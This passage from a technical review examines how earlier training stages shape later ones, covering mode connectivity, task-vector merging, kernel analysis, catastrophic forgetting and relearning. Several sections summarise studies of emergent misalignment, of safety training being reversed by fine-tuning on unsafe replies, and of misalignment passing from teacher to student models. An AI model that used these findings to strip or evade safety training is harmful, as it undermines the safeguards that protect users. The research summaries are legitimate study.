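total loss = L_clean + | 1 − L_box(mixture) | + (1/K) Σ ‖ average features with box − average features without box ‖²

The gradient of the barrier loss reaches the current weights only through the mixture. If the current weights make up 40% of the mixture, the gradient is multiplied by 0.4.

The comparison methods were plain fine-tuning at two learning rates, retraining only the output layer, and retraining the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the pretraining images had a box. In the last column, the box stays in place but the photograph comes from another class, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

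| Method | No box | Box in correct place | Box in random place | Correct box, wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Output layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Output layer, then whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

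Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated the network's reliance on the box and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than two points. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the box's position and colour together indicated the class. When 90% of the pretraining images had that cue, the network still chose the class it indicated 46% of the time on photographs from a different class.

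Part of the advantage of connectivity-based fine-tuning could come from extra data, since it also used images with boxes, while the other methods fine-tuned only on clean photographs.

Lubana and colleagues then removed one loss at a time. Without the barrier loss, the score on wrong photographs in the CIFAR-10 setting above was 24.4%, so the invariance loss accounted for most of the effect. In the matching CIFAR-100 setting, however, removing the barrier loss raised that score from 14.6% to 81.6%.

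Using the barrier loss alone moved a network out of its basin and changed its strategy, but did not determine the new strategy, which could also be bad. In one dataset, Lubana and colleagues added pictures of clothing to photographs, and the type of clothing indicated the class. Some networks trained without the invariance loss learned to go against this cue. When 80% of the pretraining images had the clothing, one such network scored 71.3% on images without clothing and 20.1% on images with the correct clothing.

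### Tests on language models since 2025

Later work has confirmed that barriers can appear between fine-tuned language models, but most of the evidence linking barriers to strategies still comes from BERT. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a model, changed one copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, so any divergence had to come from that change. They tested retrained versions of BERT and OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Earlier and larger changes led to higher barriers.

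Two of their findings don't fully fit the BERT results above. First, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable, both for OLMo-1B and for BERT on two tasks, which makes it harder to attribute RoBERTa's lack of clusters to longer pretraining alone. Second, for the language models, the distance between two copies' weights had little or no correlation with the barrier, whereas Juneja and colleagues found that the two were correlated. Kwok and colleagues didn't test which rules the copies had learned.

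Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that start behaving badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. They varied the learning schedule for one such dataset, hoping to reach a different low point in the loss where the model would behave better outside that dataset. No run clearly did so at a similar or lower training loss, though other schedules or methods might have. They could also predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be from the model's activations (the values inside the network) on those questions before fine-tuning. This suggests that the starting model already determined much of the outcome.

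Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, provide more direct evidence that the starting model matters. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. Only the seed differed, and the final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned every model to compute angles between cities, using examples in which all the cities came from the Americas or all came from the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between success and failure. (BERT may be a borderline case of this kind on MNLI, since its fine-tuning seed made such a difference.)

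Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' representations, or internal features, of each city. They trained two poor models to match a good model's features on ordinary pretraining text, then fine-tuned them while keeping the matching loss on. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the same poor models to copy the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed around 7%. A similar transfer helped Pythia-160M, a small language model, combine two separately learned facts. Accuracy was 22% with plain fine-tuning, 26% when the model was held to its own original features, and 40% with the transfer. Both the initial matching and the matching loss during fine-tuning were necessary, so the gains don't come from a better starting point alone.

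In another version of the experiment, the pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Fine-tuning on exactly those missing relations didn't get any model to generalize across the two groups in 25 attempts. Feature matching from a model that had seen both groups together did help. This is a clearer case of an early stage limiting a later one than the false box, because here the later data contained the missing information.

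Yang and Park didn't measure barriers between models, and doing so probably wouldn't have distinguished the models that generalize well from those that generalize poorly. Each model started from its own random weights, so there is probably a barrier between almost any two of them, including two that generalize equally well.

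## Task vectors and merging: what follows if training updates simply add up

Yang and Park's results suggest that pretraining builds features that help determine how a model generalizes from later data. An early fine-tuning stage could shape later ones in the same way if it changed those features, but fine-tuning may change the model too little to do that. People routinely add up the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs and get one model with several skills, which would be surprising if each run had reorganised the network. If fine-tuning doesn't change the features, a short calculation shows that its effect on later training is limited but not zero.

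### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning runs

A task vector is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They multiply a task vector by a number λ and add it to the weights of a model with the same architecture. With λ = 1 on the original model, this simply gives back the fine-tuned model. A value between 0 and 1 applies part of the change, and a negative value subtracts it, which can remove a skill. Adding the task vectors of T tasks to the base weights θ_0 gives one model meant to handle all of them:

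θ_merged = θ_0 + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T)

Averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from one base is a special case of adding task vectors. The average of T such models is the base plus 1/T times the sum of their task vectors, so averaging eight models means adding their task vectors with λ = 1/8.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound that helps explain why averaging two such models does little damage:

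loss(average) − ½(loss_1 + loss_2) ≤ (L/8) × distance²

L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and the distance is between the two models' weights. Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter. But the bound doesn't guarantee a model that is good at both tasks, because if each model is good only at its own task, the average of their two losses on either task may already be high.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, tests merging on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, using eight image classification tasks that include car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. The smallest version of CLIP had a mean accuracy of 48.3% without fine-tuning, 66.3% after averaging the eight fine-tuned models, and 70.8% after adding their scaled task vectors. With 20 tasks, the gains were much smaller. The original model scored 56.1%, averaging gave 61.0%, and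 adding task vectors gave 60.5%.

### Why merging suggests that fine-tuning is nearly linear

Write f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x with weights θ. For a small enough change in the weights,

f(x; θ_0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · τ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output on x, not of the loss, so it measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. Training is in the linear regime if this approximation stays accurate throughout. These sensitivities, which act as the model's features, then stay fixed, and adding two task vectors adds their effects on every output.

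A good merge also requires each task vector to change the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For example, adding the vector for traffic signs must not change the answers about digits. Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied this property, known as weight disentanglement, in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. Linearity doesn't guarantee it. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) trains models in the linear regime and still adds a penalty to encourage disentanglement.

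Adding the task vectors at full strength (λ = 1) fails badly, though the sum would match all eight specialists if the vectors acted linearly and without interference. *Weight Weaving* (Chaves, Valle and Avila, 2025) tested the smallest CLIP on the same eight tasks. The merged model averaged 68.4% at λ = 0.3 but only 19.8% at λ = 1, far below the model with no fine-tuning. For the largest version, the scores were 82.9% and 11.4%. Most reports of successful merging therefore concern task vectors scaled down to a fraction of their size, where a linear approximation is much more likely to hold.

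A perfectly linear model would also fail at full size if its task vectors interfered, so the failure doesn't prove that fine-tuning is nonlinear. Interference seems to be a large part of the problem. A method in Crisostomi's thesis splits each layer's weight change into directions, keeps the most important ones for each task, and makes the directions from different tasks as close to perpendicular as possible before adding them. In Chaves and colleagues' tests, it scored 83.6% at λ = 1.

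Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested linearity more directly. They fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way, then applied the task vectors to the linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. The approximation did worse on individual tasks, so ordinary fine-tuning had relied on nonlinear effects. When they trained the approximation directly, the resulting task vectors merged better than ordinary ones, by up to 5 percentage points for adding tasks and up to 13 for removing them, according to Crisostomi. This change would have made no difference if ordinary fine-tuning were already linear.

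Crisostomi also notes that randomly initialised networks lack disentanglement, which emerges from large-scale pretraining. So even the tendency of later updates to add up comes from an earlier stage.

### Task vectors as gradients

Another explanation for merging is that a task vector is roughly one large gradient step. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove that this is exact after one epoch (one pass through the data) of full-batch gradient descent:

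τ = −η × gradient of the task's loss at θ_0

The proof is short, because full-batch training uses all the data for each step, so one epoch is one step. Adding the task vectors from one epoch on each task therefore gives the same weights as one step of training on all the tasks together. After more epochs, the two procedures give different weights. For a small learning rate η, the gap is proportional to η² and depends on the curvature (second derivatives) of the losses.

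Real fine-tuning uses small batches, so one epoch contains many steps, and it usually uses an optimizer such as Adam that rescales the gradient for each weight. The theorem covers neither. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on seven image benchmarks. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and gradients from the first five epochs pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the first epoch's gradient. Merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging them after full training.

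That supports the modest claim that much of a short fine-tuning run follows the direction visible at its start. *Task Vector Descent* shows that this holds less well over longer training. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 on ten kinds of text in turn, keeping only a fraction of the task vector after each block of training. If the gradient stayed the same throughout a block, keeping 60% of the vector would be equivalent to training with 60% of the learning rate. With blocks of a single batch, the two performed nearly identically. With blocks of 512 batches, the average loss improved by 0.463 bits per token when 60% of the vector was kept, 0.412 with the lower learning rate, and 0.386 when the whole vector was kept at the full rate.

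The gradient had changed within the longer blocks. The features may have changed, or the errors may have shrunk while the features stayed fixed, since smaller errors also produce smaller gradients. In a linear model, the errors shrink and the features stay fixed whenever the model learns.

### Holding fine-tuning in the linear regime

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for conditions under which fine-tuning must stay close to its linear approximation. They add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

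total loss = task loss + (λ/2) × (distance from θ_0)²

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the scale of a task vector. For squared loss and a sufficiently smooth network, they prove that the distance from θ_0 after training time t is at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. With λ = 0.1, that factor never exceeds 10, however long training runs. Without the penalty, the factor is t, so the bound grows without limit.

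They then bound the gap between the outputs of the real network and those of the linear one. The guarantee holds throughout training only if the penalty is strong enough, and the larger the model's initial error on the new data, the stronger it must be. Too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task well. Even with a strong enough penalty, the bound grows with training time, so it is too loose to be of much use for a very long run.

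The paper shows that a developer can keep fine-tuning near the linear regime, but not that fine-tuning stays there by itself, so its title is broader than its result. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite earlier work by Malladi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a language model behaves linearly only under some conditions. A meaningful prompt, which presents the task as text for the model to complete, was critical. Such a prompt may help by putting the model's first answers closer to the target, which leaves less to correct.

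Whether weights can be mixed successfully also depends on the amount of training. *Task Vector Descent* followed a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model through 20,000 steps of SFT on mathematics problems. Mixtures of the starting weights and each later checkpoint showed no pronounced drop in accuracy on school mathematics. Accuracy did drop sharply when Qwen2.5 base weights were mixed with those of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models made by training the base models on about 5.5 trillion further tokens. At seven billion parameters, the base model solved 63.4% of a set of programming problems and the coder model 68.8%, but a mixture of 40% coder and 60% base weights solved 18.2%. The mixture averaged 43.8% on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.8% for the base model and 65.1% for the coder model.

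*Task Vector Descent* mixed whole checkpoints and found a barrier at all three sizes it tried, so the barrier in Wang's experiments on similar models probably didn't come from mixing only some of the weights. The smooth SFT result shows only linear mode connectivity, which is a weaker property than linearity because accuracy can stay high along a line while the features change.

### Two stages with fixed features

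Suppose, then, that fine-tuning does stay in the linear regime. What can an earlier stage do to a later one?

The answer depends on the kernel K, the factor in Ren's analysis of a gradient step that measures how similar two examples are to the network. It is the dot product of the two inputs' sensitivities:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x′; θ_0)

If K(x, x′) is zero, a gradient step on x′ leaves the output on x unchanged. In the linear regime, K stays the same throughout training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that fine-tuning then amounts to fitting a kernel predictor, a standard method with a closed-form solution.

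Let f1 be the model after stage 1. Stage 2 trains it on inputs X2 with targets y2, using squared loss, until it fits them exactly. Gradient descent only ever moves the weights along the sensitivities of the training inputs, so the total change in the output on any x is a weighted sum of kernel values:

f2(x) = f1(x) + K(x, X2) a

The list a holds one weight per training example. To find it, put the training inputs themselves into the formula. The model must end at y2 on X2, so K(X2, X2) a has to equal y2 − f1(X2), the error left over from stage 1. Solving for a gives

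f2(x) = f1(x) + K(x, X2) K(X2, X2)⁻¹ (y2 − f1(X2))

This assumes that no training example's sensitivities are a combination of the others', so that the inverse exists. A distance penalty like the one above would leave some of the error uncorrected.

Stage 1 sets the starting output f1(x) and the leftover error y2 − f1(X2). Everything else in the formula comes from the kernel and the stage 2 data. So stage 1 can change how much there is to correct, but not how a given correction spreads to other inputs. Where K(x, X2) is zero, stage 2 leaves the output at f1(x).

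The smallest useful example is a model with two weights, which start at w = (0, 0), and output f(x) = w · x. Its sensitivities are the input x, so K(x, x′) = x · x′.

1. Stage 1 teaches that the input (1, 0) should give 1. The output is 0, so the error is 1, and training moves the weights to w = (1, 0).
2. Stage 2 teaches that the input (1, 1) should give 0. After stage 1 its output is 1, so the leftover error is −1. The kernel of (1, 1) with itself is 2, so a = −½, and the weights become (1, 0) − ½(1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5).

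The output on (1, 0) is now 0.5, so stage 2 has undone half of what stage 1 taught. The output on (0, 1), which neither stage trained on, has fallen from 0 to −0.5. Without stage 1, the output on (1, 1) would already have been 0, and stage 2 would have changed nothing.

| Training | Final weights | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
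| Stage 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stage 2 only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 1, then stage 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Stage 2, then stage 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate task vectors, added | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both lessons at once | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The input (1, −1) has a kernel value of zero with (1, 1), so stage 2 leaves its output at 1. The two orders give different models, even though the features haven't changed. Adding the separate task vectors also differs from training on both lessons at once, and it gets the second lesson wrong. Linearity means that the effects of two given weight changes add up, but training from a different starting point can still produce a different weight change.

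### What happens to a difference between two models

The formula also shows what a shared later stage does to two models that had different first stages. Write d1(x) for the difference between their outputs before stage 2 and d2(x) for the difference after it. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's gives

d2(x) = d1(x) − K(x, X2) K(X2, X2)⁻¹ d1(X2)

The targets y2 have cancelled, so in the linear regime, how much of the difference survives depends on the later data's inputs but not on its targets. The difference vanishes on the training inputs, since both models now fit the same targets. On other inputs it shrinks, survives or appears for the first time, depending on the kernel.

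The last case is a simple kind of hidden difference. In the example, the model that had stage 1 and one that didn't both output 0 on (0, 1) before stage 2, so a test on that input can't distinguish them. After identical training on (1, 1), they output −0.5 and 0 on (0, 1), respectively. But a test on (1, 1) would have revealed the difference before stage 2. If two models share a kernel and agree on all the later training inputs, the later stage changes both by the same amount. So if two checkpoints give the same outputs on the later training inputs but respond differently to training on them, their kernels must differ, or training must have left the linear regime.

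Yang and Park's models came from different pretraining runs, so they had different kernels and could generalize differently from the same fine-tuning data. Pretraining can therefore shape all later learning even if every fine-tuning stage is perfectly linear. A fine-tuning stage can do something similar only if it changes the kernel.

It is hard to tell by looking at later training data how far their effects reach. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much fitting a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs. The bound rises with the square of the initial error and with the overlap between the sensitivities of the training examples and those of the other inputs. In their experiments with linear and simple nonlinear models, the size of the side effects followed this overlap rather than the distance between the inputs.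 Later data on a seemingly unrelated subject could therefore still disturb what the model learned earlier.

Keeping the weights close to where they started doesn't solve this. In the two-weight example, stage 2 makes the smallest weight change that corrects its error, and it still removes half of the first lesson. Awasthi and colleagues' bound gets weaker as the number of training examples grows, so it is more useful for a small edit than for a long SFT stage.

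### Task vectors from sequential training

Most merging experiments fine-tune each model separately from the same base, whereas training in stages starts each stage from the previous one's weights. Chaves and colleagues compared the two approaches by splitting CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. In one version they fine-tuned the pretrained model separately on each task, and in the other they fine-tuned it on the tasks in sequence. The task vectors from separate fine-tuning were nearly perpendicular, while those from sequential fine-tuning were highly correlated. The researchers attribute the correlation to starting each task from the previous task's weights.

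It is tempting to read this as evidence that early tasks steer later ones, but the way they define the vectors would produce a correlation anyway. They measure every vector from the original pretrained weights. If s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on are the changes made during each task, the sequential vectors are

τ_1 = s_1, τ_2 = s_1 + s_2, τ_3 = s_1 + s_2 + s_3, …

Each vector contains all the earlier changes. If the ten changes were all equally long and exactly perpendicular, so that no task affected the direction of any other, the ninth and tenth vectors would still have a cosine similarity of √(9/10), or about 0.95. The first and tenth would have a similarity of √(1/10), or about 0.32.

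The same overlap probably explains why adding sequential vectors works so badly. Every vector includes the first change, so adding T of them at λ = 0.3 applies that change 0.3 × T times. That is 1.5 times for five tasks, 3 for ten, 6 for twenty and 15 for fifty. The smallest CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.7% with five tasks to 48.2% with ten, 3.6% with twenty and 1.7% with fifty.

A better test would compare only the change made during each task, s_t, with the task vector from training on that task separately. If the tasks don't interact, the two should match, apart from noise. They don't match in the two-weight example, because stage 2 changes the weights by (−0.5, −0.5) after stage 1 but doesn't change them on its own. So a mismatch alone wouldn't show that the features had changed. One would first have to subtract the part of the mismatch that the leftover error predicts.

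### Leftover error and feature change

For very short stages, this subtraction can be done on paper. Take one gradient step on dataset A and then one on dataset B. Compared with computing both steps at the base weights and adding them, as merging does, the sequence ends in a slightly different place. The gap is η²H_B g_A, the same term that made the order of two steps matter in the account of gradient steps above. With the loss defined as half the sum of squared errors, the curvature matrix H_B has two parts:

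H_B = Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ + Σ (f(x) − y) ∇²f(x)

Both sums run over the examples in B. The first sum is present in any linear model and reflects how the step on A changes the errors left to correct on B's data. The second sum contains ∇²f, which measures how the sensitivities change as the weights move, so it is zero in the linear regime. This second sum would let an early stage alter the features that later training uses.

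Successful merging is evidence that the second part is small, at least for short fine-tuning runs and scaled-down task vectors. It is weaker evidence about the first part, because the standard tests combine tasks such as classifying digits and classifying satellite photographs, whose inputs have little in common. Successive training stages of a language model often use similar prompts, so the second stage has far more opportunity to correct or overwrite what the model learned in the first.

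Successful merging is also compatible with path dependence. Suppose tasks A and B merge perfectly because neither affects the model's behavior on the other's inputs. A model trained on A and then on B still differs from one trained only on B, because the effects of training on A persist.

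## What an earlier stage leaves behind: forgetting, faster relearning and lost plasticity

Researchers in continual learning, where networks train on one task after another, have found three effects. New training overwrites old behaviour. A network often relearns the old behaviour faster than it first learned it. Long training on changing tasks can also leave a network less able to learn anything new. The last two effects mean that an early stage can matter even after the behaviour it taught is gone.

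Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviours when a model trains on something new. The two-weight model in the discussion of fixed features lost half of its first lesson this way. The loss function for the second lesson doesn't measure performance on the first, so gradient descent does nothing to preserve what the model learned earlier.

That model also shows one reason for faster relearning. If the first lesson were repeated, the model would have only half of the original error to correct. Yet its output of 0.5 would fail a test that counted only outputs above 0.6 as correct, and the model would seem to have forgotten everything.

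### Lost plasticity

Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep learning from new training. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which involved distinguishing two kinds of object. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning. Resetting a few little-used neurons throughout training prevented the decline.

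Language models go through far fewer stages, but some of those stages are very long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that after instruction tuning, an OLMo-1B checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining goes on. That explanation fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

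Greater sensitivity differs somewhat from lost plasticity, because a sensitive model may learn the new task perfectly well while losing more of its old abilities. Benchmark scores after fine-tuning reflect both effects, so they can't show which one caused the decline.

### A formula for relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of both forgetting and relearning. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model's answer to a random prompt falls in a chosen set of "aligned" answers:

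S(θ) = average over prompts x of Σ π_θ(y | x), summed over the aligned answers y

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to input x. The set can hold any kind of answer. It contains safe replies in one experiment, positive film reviews in another, and harmful advice in a third.

The formula for how S changes is easiest to read when the answer is a single token and a step on one token's raw score has no direct effect on any other token's. (The kernel is then the identity matrix.) Let aᵢ be the probability of token i given that the answer is aligned, bᵢ its probability given that the answer isn't, and tᵢ its share of the training data. One gradient step changes the score by about

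ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ tᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

rebound force = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model. The sum Σ aᵢ² measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it chooses among ten refusals with equal probability. A model with a high score and narrow aligned answers therefore has a strongly negative rebound force.

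Two models with the same score can change differently when trained on the same data. Suppose each model can give five aligned answers and five unaligned ones, and gives an aligned answer half of the time. The unaligned answers are all equally likely. The training data always use the same aligned answer, a refusal, R. The first model gives all five aligned answers equally often. The second was once trained on R and still gives it more often than the other four.

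| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score S | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of R among aligned answers | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of each other aligned answer, among aligned answers | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Driving force | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rebound force | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change in S | 0.05η | 0.125η |

The second model's score rises 2.5 times as fast, which Huang and colleagues call the rehearsal priming effect. It requires no change in the model's features, since both models have the same kernel. The models differ in their leftover error. The alignment score doesn't show this difference, but a test could detect it before any retraining, because the overall probability of R is 0.1 in the first model and 0.3 in the second.

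The formula doesn't include the pretrained model, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull back towards it. Training corrects the gap between the data and the model's predictions, and the two forces are the two sides of that gap. If the data match the predictions exactly, the forces cancel. If the driving force is zero and both kinds of answer are equally narrow, the rebound force moves S towards 0.5, whatever S was before fine-tuning. So the formula explains why a one-sided model can be easy to shift, but not why it should return to its original score.

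For real language models, Huang and colleagues replace the identity matrix with the kernel from Ren's analysis and add up the forces over every token of the answer. They also assume a stable kernel, meaning that the relative pattern of similarities between examples stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. This is a looser assumption than the linear regime, which keeps the kernel itself fixed. They support it with earlier experiments by Ren and Sutherland and don't apply it to pretraining. Calculating the forces in a large model takes too much compute, so their experiments test only whether behaviour follows the predicted pattern.

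### Train, reverse, re-expose

Stage 1 of the experiments taught a behaviour, stage 2 taught the opposite, and stage 3 repeated the stage 1 data. Huang and colleagues used base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and briefly trained them on ordinary instructions before stage 1. They updated all the weights, drew 8,192 examples for each stage, and used three random seeds.

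- For safety, stages 1 and 3 used safe replies to harmful prompts, and stage 2 used unsafe replies to such prompts.
- For emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, stages 1 and 3 used harmful or incorrect advice, and stage 2 used good advice.
- For sentiment, the stages alternated between positive and negative film reviews. A second version swapped the two.

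Stage 2 quickly returned the score to its starting level, no matter how long stage 1 had lasted. This happened in both directions, so misalignment was as easy to undo as safety.

To test relearning, Huang and colleagues varied the length of stage 1 and started stage 3 from a stage 2 checkpoint whose score matched the original model's. The two scores differed by at most half a percentage point for safety and sentiment, and by at most three points for misalignment, which had only 44 test prompts. In every setting, a longer stage 1 made stage 3 faster.

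They also checked whether the matched checkpoints still differed on the stage 1 text. The table gives the loss per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over the three seeds. The original model went through neither stage 1 nor stage 2.

| Stage 1 text | Original model | After 128 steps of stage 1, then stage 2 | After 1,024 steps of stage 1, then stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 2.99 | 2.88 | 2.86 |
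| Negative reviews | 3.04 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Safe replies | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Harmful advice | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.14 |

So the behaviour had returned to its old level but the model's predictions had not, as in the two-model example above. The gap between the original model and the others is hard to interpret because stage 2 also trained the model on similar text. A model that has read thousands of negative reviews will probably predict positive ones better too. The comparison between 128 and 1,024 steps is easier to interpret, but the gap there is clear only for safe replies. For harmful advice, the gap was reversed in one of the three seeds.

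The same problem affects the relearning speeds, because a longer stage 1 gives the model more practice with the topic and style of the text as well as with the behaviour. A useful control would replace stage 1 with equally long training on neutral text with the same topic and style. If that sped up stage 3 just as much, the model would have kept familiarity with such text rather than a disposition to be safe or harmful.

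Huang and colleagues tested narrowness separately with four sets of safe replies to the same prompts: one fixed refusal, ten refusals, ordinary safe answers, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even from the same starting rate and even when stage 2 was ordinary instruction data. This agrees with the theory, but the fixed refusal is also much shorter than a full answer, and they don't describe a control for length.

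### Response length and the reversal of emergent misalignment

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that length mattered a great deal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, and ran a second sequence that began and ended with good advice. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model grade them.

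At first, recovery seemed almost instant. Forty examples of good advice sharply reduced the misalignment, and in the loop that began with bad advice, the model then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. This looked like strong evidence that the good advice gave lasting protection.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again, so the apparent protection had come from a superficial difference between the datasets. They also report in the abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared with this control, although their detailed results mainly concern the return of misalignment.

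Reply length can't fully explain Huang and colleagues' result in the same way, because within each setting all their stage 3 runs used the same kind of data and differed only in how long stage 1 lasted. But it could still be part of what the models retained. A model trained to write long, careful replies may return to that format quickly, and the grader may count more of those replies as safe. This objection applies less to the sentiment experiments, because positive and negative reviews are probably similar in length.

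A larger set of experiments shows how completely later training can reverse emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 narrow datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each prompt had a good answer and a bad one. They made 12 misaligned versions of a model, one per dataset, and retrained each version separately on the good answers from each dataset. They ran all 144 combinations on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

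One pass through about 4,100 good examples brought misalignment close to zero in most combinations, on test prompts covering 29 subjects. The good examples didn't have to share the subject or task of the bad ones; good advice about sport could repair a model misaligned by bad medical summaries. The experiments measured the models' final misalignment, not how quickly it fell, so they neither support nor contradict faster relearning. Askin and colleagues also didn't test whether the repaired models would become misaligned again more easily.

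Askin and colleagues found that misalignment was harder to pass on than to remove in experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from training data that seem harmless. Misaligned teachers based on Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 52% of the time on average. Their students, which started out aligned, did so 30% to 41% of the time, depending on the training method. When the researchers reversed the roles, an aligned teacher made misaligned students almost fully aligned again.

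In both directions, the student and teacher differed by one round of narrow fine-tuning, so the difference in their weights doesn't explain the asymmetry. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training does, which would be a lasting effect of an early stage. A simpler possibility is that reaching a low misalignment rate is easier than matching a teacher's high one, because the rate can't fall below zero and many different changes to a model could bring it close to that.

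They also varied an early stage directly, in small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which the researchers labelled "aligned" and "misaligned". The share of misaligned answers in pretraining varied from model to model. All the models then went through the same alignment training, followed by eight training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area.

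The pretraining mix made little difference for an easy task, but for a hard one, raising the misaligned share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the rate of misaligned answers outside the trained combination of task and subject, from 7% to 15%. That rate also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the trained combination. So the effect of the same eight steps seemed to spread further in models that had seen more misaligned answers in pretraining. However, the rates aren't adjusted for how often each model gave misaligned answers before the last stage, so some of the increase may be left over from pretraining.

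### Can the order of training be read from the model?

Looking inside a model avoids some of the problems with behavioural tests. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions about 16,000 famous people. They replaced every name with a random string, so the model couldn't use what it already knew about them, and each person appeared in only one stage. They then asked the finished model a new kind of question about each string, such as what it meant, and recorded its activations.

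The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the activations whether a string came from the first stage or the last. On strings the probe hadn't trained on, it was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stages closer together were harder to tell apart. When they averaged the activations for each stage, the six averages lay in training order along a single direction, and this direction was similar in separate runs with different data.

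The probe failed, as it should, when the model had trained on all six datasets mixed together or had no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the stage labels. To test whether the probe was merely detecting confidence or the size of the activations, they selected strings so that early and late stages had matching distributions of six activation statistics and, separately, of seven statistics of the model's output scores. At most positions in the question, this lowered the probe's accuracy no more than removing the same number of strings at random.

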